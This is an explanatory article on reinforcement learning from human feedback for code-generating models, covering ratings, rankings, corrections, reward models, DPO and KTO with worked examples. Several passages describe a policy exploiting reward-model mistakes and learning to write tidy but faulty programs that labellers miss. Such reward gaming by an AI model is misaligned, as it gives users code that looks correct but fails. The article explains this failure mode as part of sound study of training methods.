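# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for code-generating language models

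## What human feedback on code is and how it enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify, where people often know which of two answers they prefer but could not write down the rule. The release of ChatGPT made the technique widely known. Developers also apply it to language models that write programs, with programmers or hired labellers judging the code.

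Unlike a chat reply, code can be run, so developers can often find out whether a function works without asking anyone. Automatic checks cost less than human feedback, so the value of human feedback on code depends largely on what people notice that the checks miss.

### How a code model is made

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete or edit programs. Its architecture is that of general-purpose language models. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation*, put the difference in the training data, which is mostly code with a smaller share of ordinary text and mathematics. The model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. The probability of a whole program $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

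$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training adjusts these probabilities, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of existing code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe training Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the first GitHub Copilot. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes and trained on 100 billion tokens. A model trained this way continues a file the way files on GitHub tend to continue, and those files include a lot of poor code.

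The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on standalone functions known to be correct. This narrows what the model imitates, but the training objective still only compares the model's tokens with the example's tokens and takes no account of what the program does when run.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete programs of its own instead of learning from an example answer. Some procedure gives each program a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. In *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024) formally define the state as the text so far and the action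 as the next token, with a reward that usually arrives only when the program is finished. A function of two hundred tokens then gets a single score, and the learning algorithm has to work out which tokens contributed to it.

The reward in reinforcement learning can come from running tests or from a model of human preferences. Lambert therefore distinguishes preference fine-tuning, where RLHF is the main method, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Current developers use both, alongside supervised fine-tuning.

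### One request, two programs

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. A code model offers two candidates. Program A is easy to follow:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    """Return the sorted unique elements that both lists share."""
    shared = [item for item in l1 if item in l2]
    shared.sort()
    # remove repeated items
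    return list(set(shared))
```

Program B is a single line with no explanation:

```python
common = lambda a, b: sorted({*a} & {*b})
```

B is correct. A is wrong because its last line converts the sorted list to a set, a data type that keeps no order. The numbers happen to come out sorted for many small inputs, but given the list 6, 8, 1 as both arguments, A returns 8, 1, 6. The example is adapted from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which shows a ChatGPT function that passed a standard benchmark's tests despite the same mistake.

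A rating is a judgement of one output on its own, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of seven. A labeller who skims both programs might give A a 6 for its named steps and B a 4, while one who tries the awkward input might give A a 2. Ratings have no fixed reference point, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes the burden this puts on raters, who must use the scale consistently from one day to the next.

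A ranking orders two or more outputs for the same prompt. The smallest ranking is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs and a label for the better one. The label here might be "B over A", with no reason or margin. People find comparisons easier to give than ratings, according to the same survey, but each label carries little information, and a model that learns from it can favor the wrong feature. "B over A" is equally consistent with a preference for correct ordering, for short programs, or for programs without comments. Distinguishing these explanations requires many more pairs in which those features don't all favor the same output.

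A correction is a person's edit of a program, or written advice on how to fix it. A programmer might change A's last line to `return sorted(set(shared))`. That edit shows where the fault is and how to fix it, which neither a rating nor a ranking does. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises a correction as a pair $(\xi, \Delta\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the original behaviour, $\Delta\xi$ is the change to it, and $\xi + \Delta\xi$ is the improved behaviour. Developers can use the edited program both as an example answer for supervised fine-tuning and as the preferred program in a preference pair with the original. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes a related choice for demonstrations, which can train the policy directly or help train a reward model as examples of behaviour deserving the highest score.

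Written advice ("the set loses the order, so sort last") needs a further step before it can change the model. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model receives its first answer and the advice, then writes several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best takes the advice into account, and the researchers fine-tune the model on it. All corrections require the person to know how to fix the program. They also don't compare alternatives, so an edit to program A doesn't record whether its style is better than program B's.

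Implicit feedback is a signal that developers infer from what users do. Suppose a programmer's editor shows A as a grey suggestion. She presses Tab to accept it, and two days later, after a bug report, she deletes the last line. Another programmer sees B and keeps typing. The product's logs now contain an acceptance, a later deletion and a dismissal, without either programmer having filled in a form. These events are hard to interpret. The first programmer may have wanted only A's outline, and the second may have dismissed B because it appeared too late or because he could not tell at a glance whether it worked.

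### The InstructGPT procedure

Most later work copies or departs from a procedure that OpenAI published in 2022. Researchers had already used human preferences to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari games or summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a general assistant, InstructGPT, which they built from the pretrained language model GPT-3.

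OpenAI first hired about forty contractors, chosen through a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from users of OpenAI's interface and some from the contractors themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations, with about 13,000 training prompts, produced the starting model for the later stages of training.

Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which learns from judgements of outputs to score new ones. The model was a fine-tuned language model with its final layer removed, so that it produced a single number instead of predicting tokens. The team trained it so that the gap between two scores predicted the odds that a labeller would prefer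 one answer to the other.

The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further unlabelled prompts. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy. From each reward the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. KL divergence measures this drift, growing as the two models' output distributions move apart. The penalty guards against overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward score still means better output. The team could then collect fresh rankings of the new policy's answers and repeat the process, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

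In the running example, labellers would rank A, B and perhaps two other attempts, and the reward model would learn from the six resulting pairs. It would then score thousands of programs that no person reads. If the labellers tended to miss faults like the one in A, the reward model would probably learn to score tidy but faulty programs highly, and the policy would probably learn to write them.

InstructGPT was not a code model, and its training data contained few instructions about code. Its developers acknowledged that the labellers had to guess what each user wanted because they had not written the prompts themselves. A labeller judging a function usually has the same problem and may not know the codebase that the function has to fit into. Later methods have changed other parts of InstructGPT's training procedure. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the policy on preference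 pairs without a separate reward model.

### People, tests and model judges

Execution feedback is a signal from compiling or running code, most often whether it passes unit tests. A unit test calls a piece of a program with a chosen input and checks the output against the expected one. Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They argued for judging programs this way because the older practice of comparing text with a reference solution fails for code. For example, A and B share almost no wording, and a corrected A would look much more like the faulty A than like B.

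The same work established the usual way of reporting test results. For each problem the researchers generate $n$ programs and count the number $c$ that pass every test. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly drawn programs passes is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. With $k=1$ this reduces to $c/n$, so pass@1 is the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes the tests.

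A reward based on test results can only separate programs that the tests separate. If no test resembles the input 6, 8, 1, A and B both earn the full reward. Liu and colleagues addressed this weakness by generating extra inputs automatically, which raised HumanEval to an average of 764 tests per problem. When the tests include an input like 6, 8, 1, only B earns the reward. The reward still does not reflect that B would puzzle a beginner.

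An LLM judge is a language model prompted with criteria to grade another model's output. It can comment on B's readability, as a person can, and it costs little per program, as a test does. Unlike with a reward model of the InstructGPT kind, developers write instructions for the judge and need not train it on judgements. People may choose the criteria, but no person looks at the program, so the judge's grade is not human feedback. Published work can blur this distinction, because a "preference pair" has the same format whether its label comes from a programmer, a judge or a comparison of test results, even though these labels are based on quite different information.

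*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers and finds several ways of combining these signals. The simplest is a weighted sum, which can reward a failing program more than a passing one. Suppose a reward gives 0.4 for passing the tests and up to 0.6 for style, and a style model scores program A at 0.9 and program B at 0.2. If only B passes the tests, A earns 0.54 and B earns 0.52. A gate avoids this by counting style only for programs that pass, so A earns nothing. Masud and colleagues recommend gates or filters over sums for this reason.

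Execution results can also inform a judgement of code without replacing it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) gathered about 4,700 human votes on programs and used them to evaluate reward models, both with the code alone and with the results of running it as well, such as text logs, plots and screenshots of web pages.

### What a machine can check in a program

Code is easier to check automatically than most kinds of writing, so developers of code models rely on tests wherever they have them, but often they have none. Chen and colleagues point out that a user of an autocomplete tool types half a line and supplies no tests. In a large codebase, tests may exist but take long to run.

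A program can pass its tests and still leak data to an attacker, be too hard for colleagues to maintain, or run slowly. *RLPF* (2026) starts from the observation that two programs can pass the same tests but differ greatly in running time. A model asked to fix one function may also rewrite the whole file around it, and the tests will often still pass because they check only behaviour.

Fit with intent is the hardest of these to check automatically, because users leave details out of their requests. The user who asked for common elements did not specify what should happen if the lists mix numbers with words, and B stops with an error in that case. Anyone writing a test for it first has to decide what the user meant.

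Researchers partly disagree about how much of this needs people. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) counts security, correctness and freedom from "code smells" (surface signs of deeper design problems) among the preferences with an objectively verifiable best answer. It counts efficiency, complexity and conciseness among those without one. Masud and colleagues are less confident about security, because reliable signals from execution are often weak or missing in work on vulnerabilities. Both positions are defensible, since a tool can flag a known dangerous pattern, but a clean report does not establish that a program is safe. Efficiency can be measured by timing a program, but there may be no provably fastest version to compare it with. The training method in *RLPF* avoids needing one by placing each correct program on a scale between a baseline and an expert's version.

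The boundary between what a program can check and what needs human judgment also moves. *SWE-IF* (2025) assembles a taxonomy of instructions about code that do not concern its function but that a program can still verify. Each such check slightly reduces the work of human judges, leaving them the qualities that nobody has yet been able to write a check for. People are also most likely to disagree about those qualities.

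### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied this conversion of judgements into rewards in several ways, which do not all address the same question. Mathematical work shows what a reward model could recover from a given type of feedback if people behaved as the theory assumes. It can identify failures that no amount of data would fix, but it cannot show how common they are. In training experiments, researchers vary the feedback and measure the resulting policy. When everything else stays fixed, these experiments give the most direct evidence of cause and effect for the models and tasks tested.

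Studies of human judges measure how well people spot faults in programs and how often they agree with each other. The results help assess the quality of the raw labels, but they don't show how much bad labels harm training. Tests of reward models measure how often a model picks the better of two programs. A high score offers only limited reassurance because the test programs are fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones that may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

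Model developers' reports describe what went into models that people use, but they rarely isolate the contribution of human feedback, and outsiders can seldom check them. Live products provide evidence from programmers doing their own work, which laboratories cannot. The best of this evidence comes from A/B experiments, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. These experiments can show whether users accept more suggestions from one version than the other, but whether users end up with better software has to be measured separately.

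## The mathematics that turns ratings, rankings and corrections into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every program the policy writes, but people judge only a small share of those programs. Developers therefore choose a loss function for each kind of feedback. A loss function is a formula whose value falls as a model's predictions get closer to the labels, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that value. Some loss functions are used to train a reward model, which then scores new programs, while others are used to train the policy directly.

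### Ratings

A score is the easiest label to use. If a labeller gives output $y$ the rating $s$, the reward model $r_\theta$ tries to predict that rating (the $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters), and the loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \big(r_\theta(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

When several people rate the same program, the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of their ratings. In the running example, a labeller who skims program A gives it a 6, and one who tries the awkward input gives it a 2. If the two kinds of labeller are equally common, the model learns a 4 for A, the same as for B. If three quarters of them skim, it learns a 5 and ranks A, the faulty program, above B.

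In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models this way on five-point ratings. They also collected comparisons of the same answers, which let them test the two formats on matched data. The ratings lost detail, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Subtracting one rating from the other cannot recover those preferences, and the team's early attempts to train on preference pairs made this way gave weak results.

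### Rankings and the Bradley-Terry model

A ranking of $K$ outputs splits into $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, as in InstructGPT. To learn scores from pairs, developers need a model of how a judge's choice depends on the quality of the two outputs. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score and makes the chance of choosing an output proportional to the exponential of its score:

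$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. When two programs have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. A score gap of 1.1 gives odds of $e^{1.1} \approx 3$ to 1, so the model predicts that 75% of judgements will favour the higher-scoring program.

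The loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Write $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

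$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores B 1.1 above A, it assigns a probability of about 0.75 to the label "B over A". The loss is $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29$ if that label is observed and $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ if the label is "A over B". The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the observed label, so the less likely label has a stronger effect on the gap (0.75 compared with 0.25).

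Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, because each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, fitting its training labels at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Lambert points out that this also stops prompts with longer rankings from dominating training.

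Some datasets also record how strongly the judge preferred the winner, for example $m = 1$ for "slightly better" and $m = 3$ for "much better". A margin loss subtracts $m$ from the score gap inside the logistic function, so stronger preferences require a wider gap. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed multiplying the whole loss by $m$ instead, so that a strong preference counts like several copies of the same pair. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, plain Bradley-Terry and the margin loss both scored 91.5. The scaled loss scored 92.7, and regression on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0. Training the regression model further with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7. In the category that includes mathematics and code, however, plain Bradley-Terry scored higher than regression, at 97.9 against 95.8. A later dataset paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference*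 (2025), kept the scaled loss.

These differences are small compared with the effect of label quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite models of the same size that scored below 60% on RewardBench's harder chat questions when trained on several older datasets, but above 80% when trained on a cleaner one. The Bradley-Terry form may not be necessary either. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), ordinary classifiers generally made better reward models, although the experiments used another reward model in place of human judges.

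Because only score gaps affect the loss, adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of zero has no fixed meaning. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The lack of a fixed scale causes a particular difficulty with code. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs in which the winner had passed every test and the loser had failed at least one. Such a model is not guaranteed to score a program with broken syntax below a valid one, so the team passed each raw score $z$ through $\ln(1+e^z)$, which is always positive, and gave exactly zero to any output that failed a syntax check.

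### Random errors in the labels

Judges slip, and the formulas show what random slips do to the scores. Take a clear-cut pair in which every careful judge would choose B, and suppose that 10% of the labels flip at random. B then wins 90% of the recorded comparisons. For a score gap $\Delta$, the expected loss is

$$-0.9 \ln \sigma(\Delta) - 0.1 \ln \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.9$, so $\Delta = \ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The flipped labels make the gap level off near this value, however many labels the developers collect. With perfect labels, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so the gap would grow until training stopped.

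Random label errors also shrink the fitted reward gap for less obvious pairs. If a share $p$ of careful judgements favours B and labels flip with probability $\varepsilon$, B's recorded share is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a true share of 75% becomes 70%, and the fitted gap falls from 1.1 to 0.85. The programs stay in the same order as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, and a developer who knows the error rate can correct for the shrinkage.

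Christiano and colleagues built such an allowance into their reward model, which they trained on comparisons of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one option is far better. A random answer is right half the time, so this is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. The predicted preference becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95%, so the gap for a clear-cut pair can grow without each mistaken label adding a very large loss.

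### From scores to a new policy

Once a reward model exists, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over programs that the policy writes. Developers subtract $\beta$ times that log ratio from each sampled program's reward. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write a program, the penalty is $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves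 variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In the final InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues added another term that rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text, because PPO alone had lowered its results on public language benchmarks.

Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss back through the model. That fails here because the model picks discrete tokens, and a small change in the parameters does not change a chosen token by a small amount. Policy-gradient methods get round the problem by differentiating the probabilities. Let $R(y)$ be the reward of program $y$ after the penalty. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

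$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

(The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this produces averages to zero.) The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own programs, so developers can estimate it by sampling programs and scoring them. The update then makes each sampled program more or less likely in proportion to its score.

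Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, from the reward before updating the model. This makes each update less noisy without changing the expected update. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage. If the reward model scores response B 1.1 above response A and the baseline lies halfway between them, B has an advantage of +0.55 and A has an advantage of −0.55.

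The log probability of a program is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies every token's term. One step therefore makes everything in A less likely, including its harmless docstring. Other programs with docstrings will score well, so over many samples the updates to docstrings roughly cancel, while the updates against ending with an unsorted set accumulate. This is why learning from one number per program takes many samples.

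PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, adds a limit on the size of each change. It compares each token's probability with its value when the program was sampled, and clips the ratio $q_t$ between them:

$$\min\big(q_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage $A_t$ adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%. The policy then has to generate new programs before training can raise that probability further.

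### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, some rearranging gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

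$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward.

Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, choosing A 80% of the time, and the reward favours B by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

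| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of B over A rise | Share of B under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | over 99.9% |

A real program's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the last factor, spread over forty tokens, is a change of only about 1.3 times per token.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible program. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

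$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both programs answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss, where $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the policy's probability of program $y$ divided by the reference model's:

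$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each scaled log ratio acts as an implied reward. A training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by the probability that the implied rewards currently give to the wrong order. This weight starts at one half, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate. When they tested summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

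DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no fresh feedback as the policy moves away from the programs in them. A related problem is that a loss on programs the policy would rarely write does little to correct the mistakes it does make. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem with two models, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and CodeQwen1.5, building about 3,000 pairs from each model's own programs and using tests to pick the winners. DeepSeek-Coder rose from 74.3% to 76.5% pass@1 on MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, when trained on its own pairs, but fell to 73.5% when trained on CodeQwen1.5's. CodeQwen1.5 improved with either set, but more with its own.

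Miao and colleagues also argue that DPO learns finer distinctions than its labels contain. In one of their two hand-picked problems, a rule based on test results gives two wrong solutions the same score, but a DPO-trained model's implied rewards for them differ by 1.05. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference corresponds to a 74% probability that the higher-reward solution is preferred. Two hand-picked problems cannot establish that the model generally ranks wrong programs sensibly.

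### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Many products collect a single thumb per answer, with no second answer to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such unpaired labels. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method uses the log ratio $\hat r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ as the implied reward and assigns each example a value:

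$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\hat r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \hat r)\big) & \text{if the label is a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The method estimates it with little computation by pairing each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt. If the policy raised the probability of the approved outputs by making many outputs more likely, $z_0$ would rise too and cancel the gain, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the approved programs.

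The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. When there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a weight in that range, their method still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the approved examples. Developers can also use ratings in this scheme by treating scores above a threshold as thumbs-up and giving extreme scores more weight.

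KTO matched or exceeded DPO at sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it used each pair only as two separate labels. Its advantage on code was slight. With one model trained on general chat data, KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems compared with DPO's 40.0%, but its pass@1 on HumanEval was 30.9% compared with 30.1%, a difference of about one problem out of 164.

DPO and KTO also treat disagreement differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the best DPO policy can favour the minority's choice when the reference model strongly favours it. In the first row of the table above, for example, 75% of judges prefer B, but the policy still writes A more often. A KTO update with equal weights moves the policy toward the majority's choice. KTO also almost ignores examples whose implied reward is far from the reference point, because the logistic curve is flat there. This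 protects the policy from many mislabelled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also lead KTO to ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

### Four uses of a correction

Developers can turn a correction into a training signal in several ways. Recall the programmer who replaced `list(set(shared))` in A's last line with `sorted(set(shared))`.

The simplest way to use a correction is as a target for supervised fine-tuning. If $y'$ is the edited program, training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$. The policy learns that the new program is good but gets no explicit signal that the old one was bad. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a related weakness in *HelpSteer3*, where a separate model trained to edit answers in response to written feedback often returned the original unchanged. They suspect this happened because human edits leave most of the text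 alone, so copying already gets most tokens right. In their data, edited coding answers grew by 782 characters on average, probably through extra comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases, while edited answers in the other categories stayed within about 100 characters of their original length. A policy trained on such targets would learn to write longer answers as well as better ones.

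The pair "edited beats original" supplies the missing negative signal and works with either the Bradley-Terry loss or DPO. It also locates the fault well, because in the DPO loss the tokens before the first change have the same context in both programs and their contributions cancel. For A, everything up to `return` cancels, and the loss acts on the choice between `list` and `sorted` (and weakly on the few tokens after it). A comparison between A and B would spread its effect over two entirely different programs. The label assumes that the edit is an improvement, which is not always true. Some editors hired for *HelpSteer3* ignored the feedback, followed their own opinion and tended to shorten the answer. The team later used those edits as the rejected responses in preference pairs, though not for code.

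*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the same edit as a target, a preference and a cost, with the cost measured by the edit distance between the two versions. An answer the user leaves unchanged has zero cost. This measure can mislead for code, because the fix to A replaces a single word, while a programmer who only dislikes the comments may rewrite several lines.

Developers can also read line-level labels from the diff, the list of lines that an edit removes, adds or leaves alone. Give each token of the original program a weight $w_t$ that is negative on removed lines and zero or slightly positive on the rest, and train on

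$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is a policy-gradient step with a separate advantage for each token. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out that a single reward for the whole output cannot supply these token-level values. A diff supplies some of them, but only roughly, because an unchanged line is not necessarily a good one. For example, A's earlier call to `shared.sort()` does nothing useful after the fix, yet the diff leaves it unmarked. If another program were fixed by adding a missing check, the added lines would have no counterpart in the original to penalise.

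A correction can also serve as a hint. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the policy first answers without help. A copy of the same model then reads the prompt together with feedback $f$ and recomputes the probability of every next token in the original attempt. Training pulls the policy toward the copy by minimising

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

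where the bar marks the copy, which stays fixed during the step. Suppose that after `return` the policy gives `list` a probability of 0.6 and `sorted` 0.1. A copy that has read "the set loses the order, so sort last" might give them 0.05 and 0.8. The log ratios are about −2.5 and +2.1 at this position and near zero at most others, so the policy learns which token to change without anyone marking it. The method depends on the model being able to use the hint. If the advice means nothing to the copy, the two distributions match and the policy learns nothing.

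The feedback in that work was error messages and sample solutions, but a person's advice could be used in the same way. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after reading a written critique, then uses the revised answers to train its first attempt. Unlike the earlier method, which fine-tuned on the revision that best followed the advice, this one corrects for the difference in distribution between revised and unaided answers.

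Hints do not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested self-distillation on writing fast code for graphics processors. The policy scored 26.3% when distilled from a copy that saw the results of running the policy's program, and 30.4% when distilled from a copy that saw only the task. The order was the same in all three repetitions. The paper's explanation is that continuous measurements such as speed already give a rich reward, so a verbal account of them is redundant. The experiment did not include written advice from people, which may contain information that no measurement provides.

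### What the theory assumes

The Bradley-Terry loss and DPO both assume that all judges share one scale of quality. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) formalizes this assumption as a single reward function for the whole population. Suppose half the judges are beginners who choose answer A nine times in ten because they can read it, and half are experts who choose answer B nine times in ten. The pooled votes split evenly, so the fitted reward gap is zero and the model rates the answers as equally good, even though each group strongly prefers one of them. InstructGPT's labellers were more alike than that. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. However, these labellers mostly judged ordinary text and had passed the same screening test.

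A single scale also rules out cycles. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to a third program, C, and 75% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this. If the dataset contains mostly B, with a few examples of A and C, then nearly all comparisons between different programs involve B. The fitted scores put A about 1.1 above B and B about 1.1 above C, which implies that only 10% of judges would choose C over A. If most outputs resemble C instead, the fitted order changes to B, C, A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which outputs the developers sampled.

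Maximum likelihood also assumes that judgements are independent, so one judge's mistake does not help predict another's. Random flips satisfy this assumption, which is why collecting more labels overcomes them, but mistakes that many judges share violate it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the standard loss does not model judges' systematic biases, which can degrade the inferred preferences.

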